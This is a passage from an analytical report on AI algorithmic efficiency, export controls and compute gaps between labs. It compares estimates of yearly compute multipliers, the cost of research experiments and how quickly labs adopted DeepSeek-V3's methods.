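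The compute needed to reach a fixed score fell faster than that. In January 2023, a model scored 15% after subtracting the marks for random guessing. By the end of the data, 26 months later, a major developer had reached this score with 50 times less compute, and a small developer had reached it with almost 8,000 times less. These are reductions of about 6x and 60x a year. The same data can therefore support 3.5x, 6x or 60x a year, depending on whether one measures average progress or the model that used the least compute, and on whether small developers are included. The 60x figure is the least relevant to chip restrictions, because 15% is a low score and a tiny model that reaches it may not be useful for much else.

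Mertens and colleagues also found differences of more than 30x between developers. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, probably because of its Phi models, which learn largely from synthetic text. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3x. That seems low given its reputation, and it depends on how one counts the parameters of mixture-of-experts models. Using all 671 billion of V3's parameters instead of the 37 billion active ones would inflate its compute 18-fold. Even models from the same company differed by 41x between the 90th and 10th percentiles of efficiency. A 30x multiplier between two labs is therefore possible, but the evidence for it comes from small models on one benchmark.

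At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute, which they say grew nearly 5,000-fold among the top models. This probably overstates the role of compute, because their best model for the first period is a 70-billion-parameter Llama, although OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 in March 2023. Their last top model is GPT-4.5, which Nesov estimates took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, only 15 times as much as GPT-4. If shared improvements added 7.5x over the same period, compute supplied a little over half of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale.

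Ho and colleagues find a similar split. On their scale, the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have added about 0.3 units a year with no growth in compute. So better methods matter a great deal at the frontier too, but the leading labs also use more chips.

### How long it takes to reach 30x

If the yearly gain stays constant, the time needed is:

years to 30x = log 30 ÷ log(yearly gain)

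The last column uses the lowest and highest yearly gains that each source considers plausible.

| Yearly gain | Source | Years to 30x | Years at the ends of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | Tadepalli, mainly for running models | 3.7 | 1.7 to 8.1 |
| 3x | The 2024 study, with Epoch AI's wider interval | 3.1 | 0.8 to 8.4 |
| 3.5x | Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 2.7 | no yearly range |
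| 6x | Ho and colleagues | 1.9 | 0.9 to never |
| 10x | Epoch AI's best guess | 1.5 | 0.9 to 4.9 |
| 16x | Scher, median | 1.2 | no overall range |
| 20x | Scher, forecast | 1.1 | 0.6 to 4.9 |
| 60x | Scher, weighted average | 0.8 | no overall range |

The time needed to reach 30x varies much less than the yearly rate of improvement. A gain of 60x a year is ten times as large as 6x, but it only shortens the wait from 1.9 years to 0.8. The dispute over whether the rate is 16x or 60x therefore matters little here, but whether it is 2x or 6x changes the wait by three years.

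By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek-V3's multiplier of 3x or 4x over American methods of a year earlier equals 12 to 15 months of progress if algorithms improve 3x a year, but only five or six months if they improve 16x a year.

### Do the gains keep multiplying?

The table assumes that each year's gain multiplies the earlier ones. Forecasts of AI progress often assume the same over much longer periods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies 1.5x a year from better hardware, 2.5x from higher spending and a gain from algorithms to get about ten times more effective compute every year. It calls this estimate conservative, and the other figures imply that algorithms contribute only about 2.7x a year.

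Nesov, who came up with the 30x figure, thinks this kind of multiplication is misleading. He compares it to a farm that grows ten times as many apples one year, ten times as many oranges the next and ten times as many pears the year after. The farm doesn't end up with a thousand times as much fruit. Cheaper hardware helps with whatever a lab trains next, but many algorithmic gains only help the models of their time. Besides the shortage of good text for larger models, he points to post-training data aimed at popular benchmarks, which helps weaker models score well. He doubts these gains add up to much.

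Nesov estimates the lasting gains from a comparison in the paper that introduced Mamba, an alternative to the Transformer. The paper reports how well the original Transformer of 2017 and a modernised version each predicted the text they were both trained on. Nesov reads the results as a gain of about 5x over six years, or 1.3x a year. At that rate, 30x would take almost 13 years. The comparison leaves out mixture of experts, as he acknowledges. If that added another 3x, the total would be 15x, or 1.6x a year, still far below 3x a year.

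Another LessWrong user replied that most improvements keep working in larger models, and gave as examples the Transformer, Chinchilla's ratio and probably reinforcement learning for reasoning. Of the few direct comparisons the user offered, one showed faster progress than the Mamba paper but well below 3x a year, and two showed about 4x a year, though one of those covered little more than a year. The user admitted that there were very few data points, but took them as proof that gains can compound for at least three years, which at 4x a year would come to 64x.

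Nesov answered that a gain counts towards future frontier models only if it still works in them and improves something people still care about. A technique that helps a small model match an old one with less compute doesn't qualify. He also thinks some apparent multipliers are measurement errors. In the report on OLMo 2, an open language model, a 2x gain disappeared after the researchers "cooled" the models by gradually making smaller adjustments to them at the end of training. Many published comparisons skip this step.

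Epoch AI raises a similar doubt about its own estimate. Almost six years passed between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, so a gain of 10x a year would make V3's methods about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. The two designs aren't different enough to explain that. If better data explains most of the difference, as the newsletter's author suspects, Nesov's objection is stronger.

How much this matters depends on the lab's goal. To match GPT-4 on today's tests, a lab can use any trick that works for a small model, even one that wouldn't help a frontier model. Scher's 150x is the fall over 28 months in the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, so for that purpose the gains did add up to more than 30x, though nobody knows how many of them would still work at larger scales. A lab trying to build the best model yet can use only the gains that work for a model that large. The times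 in the table are therefore reasonable for matching existing models, but compounding the same rates over five or ten years would probably greatly overestimate effective compute at the frontier.

### When both labs have the better methods

Algorithmic improvements that both labs have reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, but they don't change the ratio between the labs' effective compute. Suppose a compute-rich lab trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP while a compute-poor lab has 2 × 10²⁴, a thirtieth as much. If everyone's methods improve by 6x a year and neither lab gets more chips, the compute-poor lab can match that model after 1.9 years. By then the compute-rich lab's methods are also 30x better, so its latest model has 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, still 30 times as much as the compute-poor lab's.

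*International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models has recently grown by 5x a year. If both labs' compute grows at that rate on top of better algorithms, their effective compute grows by 30x a year. The compute-poor lab then matches the model after one year instead of 1.9, and it stays one year behind. If export controls freeze its compute while its rival's keeps growing by 5x a year, it still matches the model after 1.9 years, but by then the compute gap has widened from 30x to about 640x.

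## Does a shortage of chips slow the search for better algorithms?

A shortage of chips probably slows the search for compute multipliers but doesn't stop it. Testing a new method takes much less compute than training a frontier model, and labs with modest resources have found some very good methods. But AI companies spend most of their research compute on things other than the final training run, especially experiments, so a lab with more chips can try more ideas and test them in larger models. The most valuable methods also tend to give larger gains in larger runs.

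### Why scarcity might help or hurt

After V3's release, Brookings argued that engineers who can't get more chips learn to make better use of the ones they have. Epoch AI adds that a lab with little compute has more reason to try a risky method that could save a lot of it. A frontier lab's training run may be many times larger, so a failed attempt would waste many times more compute, and the lab may prefer methods it already trusts. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) expects that researchers short of compute would also run smaller experiments and drop weak ideas sooner.

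The opposing view is that ideas come from experiments, and experiments need chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) expresses this in a model that, in simplified form, looks like this:

rate of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E

A is the compute multiplier of a lab's methods, E is the compute it spends on experiments, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. Suppose β is 1 and two labs start with the same methods, but one has a tenth of the other's compute. By the time the lab with more compute has improved its methods 30x, the other has improved its own by only 3.9x. Unless the second lab copies its rival's methods, it is then about 77x behind in effective compute instead of 10x, because it has both less compute and less efficient methods.

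The model assumes that compute alone limits research, partly because this keeps the mathematics simple. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025; not the Forethought article with a similar title) uses data on four leading AI firms from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. In its estimates, labour can hardly replace compute if progress requires experiments at frontier scale, which keep getting more expensive, but a shortage of chips matters much less if researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

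### What 36 innovations cost to develop

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pre-training innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 or the earlier models they were based on. For each one, Barnett added up the FLOP used to train every model in the paper that introduced it, and noted the total speed of the chips. The Transformer, for example, took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight Nvidia P100s.

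Nine of the innovations needed almost no FLOP. They are mostly faster ways to do the same calculation, so researchers can check them without training a whole model. Some still needed a lot of hardware. For example, researchers used a system about as fast as 480 H100s to develop one method for splitting a model across chips.

For the other 27 innovations, the compute used in development grew 2.5x a year. The speed of the hardware used grew 2.1x a year across the list, while computing power per dollar grew about 1.3x a year, so researchers were also spending more. If the trends continue, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and 1,000 H100s.

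Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a cap on compute. Limiting each project to the compute used for GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of them, as would limiting researchers to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival countries, because those countries already have enough chips for this kind of research.

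DeepSeek's work supports this. The experiments behind its five innovations on the list took about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, a sixth of the compute for V3's final run. The 750 H100s that a Chinese company can still rent abroad would run them all in three weeks at 40% of peak speed.

But a cap as tight as eight H100s would have been a serious obstacle. It would have ruled out or delayed most of the techniques that made V3 efficient. The experiments for multi-head latent attention alone took 1.56 × 10²³ FLOP, which would keep eight H100s busy for about 18 months. Barnett also has hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Ten of the other 13 took more than 10²² FLOP, so fewer than half of the 36 may have been practical on eight H100s.

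The totals are also a lower bound on the compute researchers used, because papers rarely report failed experiments. The count gives every innovation the same weight, whether it saved 5% or 95% of training compute.

### Gains that grow with scale

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) divide innovations by whether their value depends on compute. Compute-independent techniques help about equally at any scale, while compute-dependent ones do little in small models but help a lot in large ones. From published results, they estimate gains of 20–50x for the Transformer and 7–11x for mixture of experts, both of which they consider compute-dependent. The compute-independent techniques they examined gave at most about 1.7x each. Josephson, whose comparison of V3 with Llama appears above, co-wrote the paper.

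The team also ran its own tests on small versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. It trained each version for 50,000 steps and measured how much sooner a model with a given technique reached the same error as one without it. A figure below 1x means the technique made training less efficient.

| Technique | Expected to help | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million |
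|---|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | At any scale | 1.84x | 1.42x |
| Rotary position embedding | At any scale | 1.87x | 1.35x |
| FlashAttention | At any scale | 1.06x | 1.00x |
| All three together | At any scale | 3.48x | 1.80x |
| Multi-query attention | At large scale | 0.67x | 0.93x |
| Sparse attention | At large scale | 0.52x | 0.96x |

Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside a model in a steady range, and rotary position embedding encodes how far apart tokens are. FlashAttention uses the chip's memory more efficiently, which cut the larger model's training time by a third without reducing the FLOP used. With multi-query attention, all attention heads share one set of keys and values, and with sparse attention, each token draws on only some of the earlier ones.

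Sanderson and colleagues take the combined gain of 3.5x as evidence that models could keep improving even if nobody got any more chips. But the gain fell to 1.8x when the model roughly doubled in size, which is odd for techniques that are supposed to work at any scale. The two compute-dependent techniques improved with size, as expected, but neither beat the plain model. The experiment used only two model sizes and short training runs, so it is weak evidence for either category.

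Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, have better evidence because they trained models of many sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. Epoch AI's comparison of Transformers with LSTMs is based on this study. A tenfold increase in compute reduced the Transformer's avoidable error by about 19% and the LSTM's by 14%, so the Transformer's advantage grows with compute. The advantage was 7.9x at the lower of the two performance levels they compared and 29x at the higher, and they extrapolate it to about 77x at the compute typical of notable models in 2017. These figures come from the current version of the paper and are slightly higher than those Epoch AI quoted. Removing four later improvements from the Transformer barely changed how it scaled, so those improvements seem to give about the same benefit at any size.

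The researchers then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical for a notable model in 2023:

352 (Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's ratio) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

On a logarithmic scale, the first two factors account for 88% of the total gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the progress since 2012 might be equivalent to only about 20x more compute, so a small lab could have adopted every published method and still gained much less than a large one.

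The total of 3,360x is very uncertain. If the difference between the two scaling slopes were 25% larger or smaller, the total could be as low as 485x or as high as 35,860x. Ho and colleagues couldn't check the result on finished models because their dataset had too few starting models spanning a wide enough range of compute.

Reaching 30x through many small gains is also harder because some techniques evidently solve the same problem. In the study, multiplying the measured gains of the individual techniques gives 21.7x over the LSTM, but a small model with all of them gained only 7.9x.

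Better data may matter more than any of these techniques. Dwarkesh Podcast's *pretraining progress is mostly data* reports small-scale tests in which data accounted for most of the pre-training gains between 2019 and 2025. If that is right, labs are mainly searching for better ways to select and filter text. That search can still take a lot of compute, since a method for finishing training on high-quality data is one of the five most compute-intensive items on Barnett's list.

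### A technique worth 2x in a small run and 10x in a large one

Suppose a new technique is worth 2x in a training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 10x in a run of 6 × 10²⁵. These are the sizes of the compute-poor and compute-rich labs' runs in the first example. Their effective compute relative to the old methods is:

| Who uses the technique | Compute-poor lab | Compute-rich lab | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
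| Neither lab | 6 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 10x |
| Only the compute-poor lab | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | 5x |
| Both labs | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁶ | 50x |

If the compute-poor lab invents the technique, the gap halves while that lab is the only user. Once its rival adopts the technique, the gap is five times as wide as it was at the start. On Amodei's illustrative scale, the compute-poor lab trails by 20 percentage points before the invention, 14 while it alone uses the technique, and 34 after its rival adopts it. The compute-poor lab's model is still better than it would have been without the technique.

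The 50x figure uses the old methods as its baseline. To match its rival's new model, the compute-poor lab needs a further 10x over the new technique, because its rival still has ten times the compute. But a tenfold difference in compute now produces a larger difference in performance. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the baseline can matter. In their extrapolation, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to dense Transformers.

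Real techniques probably improve less steeply than this. Given the slopes Gundlach and colleagues measured, a 10x compute gap between two labs using Transformers is equivalent to a 24x gap between two labs using LSTMs, since 10^(0.093 ÷ 0.067) is about 24.

A lab whose compute keeps growing also gains more from such techniques without doing any new research. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* therefore cites them as moderate evidence that a policy aimed at algorithmic research would fail if it left compute unrestricted. If a lab's compute is frozen, its multiplier stays at 2x while its rival's keeps rising.

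### What small experiments can reveal

A technique that gives a 10x gain in a large run may look useless in a small one. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that a lab that tested multi-query attention only on the 50-million-parameter model would have rejected it. Gundlach and colleagues think that limits on compute could therefore make such methods harder to discover as well as less valuable.

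The Transformer is a counterexample, because it was the most valuable innovation on Barnett's list but took among the least compute to develop. One H100 could repeat all the experiments in the original paper in little more than a day, yet Sanderson and colleagues estimate that the design was already a 20–50x compute multiplier at that scale.

DeepMind used about 10²³ FLOP to find Chinchilla's ratio, or 2,600 times as much compute as the Transformer's experiments took. The ratio corrected OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, which had led labs to put most of any additional compute into larger models and too little into more text. According to Gundlach and colleagues, later research traced this mistake partly to the small size of the models OpenAI had studied.

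Josephson thinks the best techniques need a lot of compute to test, but he reports an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who argues that labs can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress hasn't slowed even though few runs reach frontier scale. The study by Gundlach and colleagues is a good example of such extrapolation. Their final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an Nvidia chip from 2017, and clearly showed that the Transformer scaled better than the LSTM. They couldn't tell how large the advantage would become, but a lab may not need to know that to decide what to try next.

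Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a barrier for a university group. It is less of a barrier for DeepSeek or Zhipu, which have thousands of chips and can run such tests, though not as many at once as the leading labs can.

### How labs divide their compute

The number of tests matters because labs spend so much on them. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares an earlier estimate for OpenAI with figures that MiniMax and Zhipu published when they went public. It estimates the cost of final training runs from the FLOP used to train each company's released models and from assumed chip utilization and rental prices.

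| Company and period | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $4.5 billion |
| Zhipu, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $189 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $109 million |

The last column includes experiments, synthetic data generation and unreleased models. OpenAI spent 15 to 18 times as much as either Chinese company on final runs, but 24 to 41 times as much on everything else. The gap in experiments is therefore probably wider than the gap in final training runs. The gap in FLOP may differ slightly, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often and the periods don't match exactly.

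If followers could learn from the leaders which methods work, they should need fewer experiments and spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Zhipu doesn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model and would fall to about 12% without it. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

These shares also suggest that Barnett's totals leave out most of the compute used for research. If DeepSeek divided its compute in a similar way, it used three to nine times as much compute for other research as for V3's final run. The published experiments behind its five innovations would be 2–5% of that research compute, assuming its experiments used the chips as efficiently as the final run did. Nobody knows how much of the rest was necessary, but a lab with only enough compute for the published experiments would have had to guess right nearly every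 time.

Epoch AI doubts that labs with less compute innovate faster, and thinks the opposite is more likely. Besides having more compute for experiments, the richest labs can hire the most sought-after researchers. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living. OpenAI and Google also developed many of the most important innovations, including scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the Transformer.

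But several important methods have come from labs with much less compute. DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention and a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO. With GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same problem and learns from how each one compares with the group's average. This removes the need for a second model, which other methods often train to estimate how good an answer should be. Seven of the 36 innovations on Barnett's list, including FlashAttention, came from universities, and rotary position embedding came from a Chinese company.

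This is good evidence that a lab can find valuable methods without frontier-level compute, but much weaker evidence that a shortage of compute helps a lab find them. DeepSeek had less compute than OpenAI but far more than a university, and the cluster that trained V3 could have run the published experiments for all five of DeepSeek's innovations in about nine days. Barnett's list also can't show which labs innovate fastest, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep many of their methods secret. Barnett adds that developers tend to cite their own work, so the list probably overstates the Chinese share.

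### Research with the help of AI

Labs with the best models may now have another advantage, because they can use those models to look for better methods. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) reports that participants in a workshop concluded that automated AI research could give whoever does it a rapidly compounding advantage. Better models would speed up the research that produces the next models, and people would do less and less of the work. The participants also found that frontier companies were already using AI in their research, and increasingly so. Jack Clark agrees with these conclusions, but he is a co-founder of Anthropic and so has a stake in the subject.

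In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the gains from AI-assisted research to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected that to change within a few years. It thinks frontier companies could then pull further ahead even if the compute gap stayed the same. This is an informed guess, and it may already be out of date because AI is developing so quickly.

How much faster these labs can find multipliers depends on what slows their research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists several possible bottlenecks. If AI can do only some parts of a research project, people still limit how fast the rest gets done. Running AI researchers also takes compute, and so does testing their ideas. A company that gets ten times as many ideas from AI but has the same number of chips can't test them all at the same scale, so much of the benefit would have to come from choosing better experiments.

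One estimate finds that labour can hardly replace compute when frontier-scale experiments matter, which would mean that a shortage of chips strictly limits the search for better algorithms. But its data end in 2024, before AI systems did much research, and AI may turn out to be better than people at learning from small experiments.

A bottleneck in experiments would slow the leading labs without helping a compute-poor lab catch up, because the lab with the most chips would still run the most tests. If a lack of good ideas limited progress instead, the lab whose AI models were best at research would lead, and that is usually the same lab. A compute-poor lab would do better if it could use equally good models, for instance by buying access from a rival, and if small experiments were enough to develop the models' ideas. Even then, the compute-rich lab could test more of them. Google's chief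 scientist, Jeff Dean, described in 2025 how the company's researchers try many ideas in small models and take the promising ones to medium and then large scale. He hoped that automation could make the process 100 times faster. Sanderson and colleagues point out that such a search would work especially well for techniques that already help in small models, which are also the ones that a lab with few chips can most easily find for itself.

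## How quickly do labs with large training systems adopt a rival's efficient methods?

Other labs began releasing models with some of DeepSeek-V3's methods about two months after V3 came out, and a few credited DeepSeek. The big closed American labs could probably have moved just as fast, but they publish so little that outsiders can't tell which of V3's methods they adopted. The open models with known training compute used no more of it than V3 did, so they only partly show how quickly labs with large training systems adopt a rival's methods.

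### Two predictions from early 2025

In the comment with the 30x figure, Nesov predicted that V3 would "shortly" be reproduced on the much larger US training systems, so he counted DeepSeek's advantage as already lost. At about the same time, Amodei similarly expected US and Chinese labs to apply DeepSeek's efficiency gains to training runs costing billions of dollars, and to get better models for the same money.

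They disagreed about copying, though. Amodei thought US companies would match DeepSeek's costs through their own steady progress, and he limited his prediction to innovations that US labs hadn't already made. If he is right, a lab like DeepSeek gains little from keeping its methods secret, because its rivals will find equivalents anyway. His caveat makes the prediction hard to disprove, since a lab that seems to ignore V3's methods may already have had something as good.

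### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe what happens when training gets more efficient for everyone. They adapted their model from earlier work on data efficiency. In their notation:

performance = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a lab spends on training compute, fₕ converts that money into operations, and fₐ converts those operations into performance. Better chips improve fₕ and better algorithms improve fₐ.

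An improvement in either has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more labs can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, which helps the biggest spender too.

Suppose a compute-rich lab trains with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a compute-poor lab with 2 × 10²⁴, a thirtieth as much. On Amodei's illustrative scale, where ten times the compute adds 20 percentage points, the compute-poor lab might score 20% and the compute-rich lab about 50%. Suppose someone then finds a method with a 10x compute multiplier.

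| Who has the method | Compute-poor lab | Compute-rich lab | Gap in effective compute | Gap in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lab | 2 × 10²⁴ (20%) | 6 × 10²⁵ (50%) | 30x | 30 points |
| Only the compute-poor lab | 2 × 10²⁵ (40%) | 6 × 10²⁵ (50%) | 3x | 10 points |
| Both labs | 2 × 10²⁵ (40%) | 6 × 10²⁶ (70%) | 30x | 30 points |
| Only the compute-rich lab | 2 × 10²⁴ (20%) | 6 × 10²⁶ (70%) | 300x | 50 points |

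When both labs have the method, the compute needed to score 50% falls from 6 × 10²⁵ to 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This drop is the access effect, and it lets a medium-sized lab with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP match the old frontier. The compute-poor lab still can't, because it has only a third of that compute. Its score rises by 20 points, but its rival's does too, so the gap between them stays the same.

The gap can close if the task has a maximum score. After two more shared gains of 10x, the compute-poor lab would score 80% and its rival 100%, so the gap would shrink to 20 points. Another 10x gain would bring them level. Pilz and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, which classifiers have read with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. But they add that even a tiny lead can be very valuable in trading or litigation, where the aim is to beat an opponent.

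For many gains, the row where only the compute-rich lab has the method may be the most realistic. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest spenders to find many algorithmic advances first, because they can pay for big teams and top researchers. Export controls create the same inequality in hardware. A new generation of Nvidia chips improves fₕ for American labs, while Chinese labs have to wait for the chips, smuggle them or rent access to them.

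Nesov later argued that Chinese and other open labs can't stay ahead through better algorithms, because the closed labs will use the same innovations in bigger models. He expects the situation in the table's second row to become the one in the third before long. For that to happen, the compute-rich lab must learn the method or find it independently, and later models provide some evidence of how quickly this happens.

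### Later models with V3-style methods

Five model families released after V3 make a reasonable test. The details below come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025), OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and what Meta and the French company Mistral published about their models.

| Model | Months after V3 | Parameters, total and active | Training compute relative to V3 | Methods in common with V3 | Credit to DeepSeek |
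|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick (US) | 3 | 400 and 17 billion | 0.7x | Many experts, one of them shared by all tokens; 8-bit training | None for the design |
| Kimi K2 (China) | 7 | 1,040 and 33 billion | 0.9x | Fine-grained experts, latent attention | Yes, for the architecture |
| gpt-oss-120b (US) | 7 | 117 and 5 billion | about 0.8x | Mixture of experts | None; cites Google's papers |
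| Mistral Large 3 (France) | 11 | 675 and 41 billion | not disclosed | Fine-grained experts, latent attention | None in the announcement |
| Nemotron 3 Super (US) | 16 | 121 and 13 billion | 0.6x | Fine-grained experts, load balancing, multi-token prediction | Yes, for the last two |

The compute column uses the rule of thumb, except for gpt-oss. That figure is based on the 2.1 million H100 hours OpenAI reports for the model, assuming its chips ran as fast as Meta's and DeepSeek's.

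None of the four models with known compute used more than V3. So the table shows other labs adopting DeepSeek's methods, or similar ones, but it doesn't show the much larger runs that Nesov and Amodei had in mind. The closest to an exception is Llama 4 Behemoth, which Meta announced alongside Maverick but didn't release with it. Behemoth had 288 billion active parameters, and Meta trained it on 32,000 chips at 8-bit precision. If Meta trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the run took about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 16 times V3's compute. Meta probably had to plan a run that size too far ahead for V3 to have inspired it, although it could have changed some details late on.

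Moonshot AI, another Chinese lab, was the quickest to adopt V3's design as a whole. Its Moonlight model, released in February 2025, two months after V3, had a similar architecture. *Kimi K2* describes K2 as a larger version of Moonlight. For K2, Moonshot's engineers cut the number of attention heads and raised the number of experts per layer from V3's 256 to 384, with eight still active for each token. They had found that adding experts kept lowering the error for the same training compute, according to the blog post *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025).

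Mistral Large 3 is also close to V3. It is almost the same size, and its code in vLLM, a popular open-source program for serving models, builds on the code for V3. Mistral had already used mixture of experts in its Mixtral models of 2023, so it didn't need DeepSeek for that basic idea, but DeepSeek did invent latent attention.

OpenAI seems to have taken its own route. It traces gpt-oss's mixture of experts to Google papers from 2017 to 2022, and the model card's reference list contains no DeepSeek paper. To save memory, OpenAI used grouped-query attention, an older method in which several attention heads share keys and values. It also limited half of the 36 layers to the most recent 128 tokens. At 16-bit precision, the other 18 layers need:

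8 shared heads × 64 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes × 18 layers ≈ 37 kilobytes per token

DeepSeek-V3 needs about 70 KB of key-value cache per token, more than gpt-oss. The comparison slightly favors gpt-oss because V3 is a much bigger model, with 61 layers, but OpenAI clearly kept the cache small without latent attention. This fits Amodei's view that US labs would find similar savings in their own way.

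### What Nvidia took, and what it changed

Nvidia's engineers explain their choices in more detail than the other American developers in the table, and they name their sources. Nemotron 3 Super balances the load between experts with DeepSeek's method of adjusting routing scores, plus a small conventional penalty. Nvidia set the size of each adjustment to 0.001, the weight of the penalty to 0.0001 and the weight of multi-token prediction to 0.3. DeepSeek had published the same three values for V3, although it lowered two of them late in training. Finding good settings normally takes many test runs, so Nvidia probably saved some work.

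Nvidia still checked DeepSeek's results itself. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) reports a test of multi-token prediction on a model with 8 billion active parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks listed, by about 2.4% on average. In DeepSeek's test, the technique had helped a lot with programming and slightly lowered the MMLU score. Nvidia saw gains of 1.2 points on MMLU and only 1.3 on a programming test. The method helped both labs, but the gains were spread differently across tasks, so labs have good reason to repeat a rival's experiments before building on them.

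Nvidia then improved the technique. When a trained model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them together, the speedup depends on how many of the drafted tokens it keeps. With drafts of seven tokens, Nemotron 3 Super kept an average of 3.45 per check, compared with 2.70 for DeepSeek's R1. Nvidia had trained one prediction head to predict several steps ahead instead of training a separate head for each step. It still used a version of this method in October 2026, according to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026).

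Low-precision training shows how a lab with better hardware can take an idea further. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia trained Nemotron 3 Super mostly with 4-bit numbers, for all 25 trillion tokens, and rescaled them in groups of 16 instead of DeepSeek's 128. On smaller models, the error with 4-bit training stayed within 1% of the error with 16-bit training. Nvidia's GB300 chip can in theory multiply 4-bit numbers three times as fast as 8-bit ones, but the H800 has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic. Training with 4-bit numbers therefore lets American labs get more out of each chip, using hardware that the US government won't let Nvidia sell to China.

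Labs also adopt smaller ideas from rivals. To judge a half-trained model, developers often have to finish a copy of it with a separate cooling-down run. Nvidia instead averaged several recent versions of the model, following work by the Ling team at China's Ant Group and others. Its engineers estimate that this could save about 16% of the pre-training compute on a schedule like theirs. This is one of the small multipliers Amodei described, and few people outside the field would notice a lab adopting it from a rival.

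### How long adoption takes

Counting from V3's release understates how long other labs had known about some of its methods. DeepSeek had published fine-grained experts in January 2024 and latent attention in May 2024, many months before V3. Latent attention spread slowly at first. *Hardware-Centric Analysis of DeepSeek's Multi-Head Latent Attention* (2025) cites two papers on converting existing models to it, both from February 2025, nine months after DeepSeek introduced the method but only two months after V3 made it famous. V3's success may have done more to spread latent attention than the original description did, because it showed that the design worked in a large model.

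On the other hand, release dates make adoption look slower than it was, because a lab has to test a method, then train, post-train and check the model before releasing it. V3's main training run alone took almost two months. If the main run for gpt-oss or Kimi K2 took about as long and was followed by another month or two of work, its developer must have settled the design within three or four months of V3's release.

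By 2026, V3's approach was widely used. The survey *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) says the most common design for large models has fine-grained experts, sometimes a shared expert, and routing that takes account of how the chips are connected. It includes DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 in this group. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a South Korean model that combines methods from two Chinese labs, using DeepSeek's latent attention and QK-Clip, a technique Moonshot introduced with K2 to keep training stable.

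Chinese labs also adopt methods from US labs. Researchers at Meta published multi-token prediction in April 2024, and DeepSeek used it in V3 eight months later. Nvidia announced LatentMoE in December 2025 and published the full paper, *LatentMoE* (2026), in January. The method compresses each token before sending it to the experts, which reduces the data moved between chips and lets the model use more experts for about the same running cost. In Nvidia's test of two models of equal size, the one with LatentMoE scored 52.9 on MMLU-Pro, compared with 48.3 for the one without it.

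Seven months after the announcement, Moonshot released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that uses what it calls "Stable LatentMoE". In *Kimi K3*, Moonshot claims that this and other changes to the architecture make scaling about 2.5x more efficient than in K2. The name strongly suggests that the idea came from Nvidia, though Moonshot could have developed much of its version independently. The method reduces traffic between chips, which is especially useful to a lab without Nvidia's fastest racks, so it may help Moonshot more than Nvidia.

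### Reproducing R1's training

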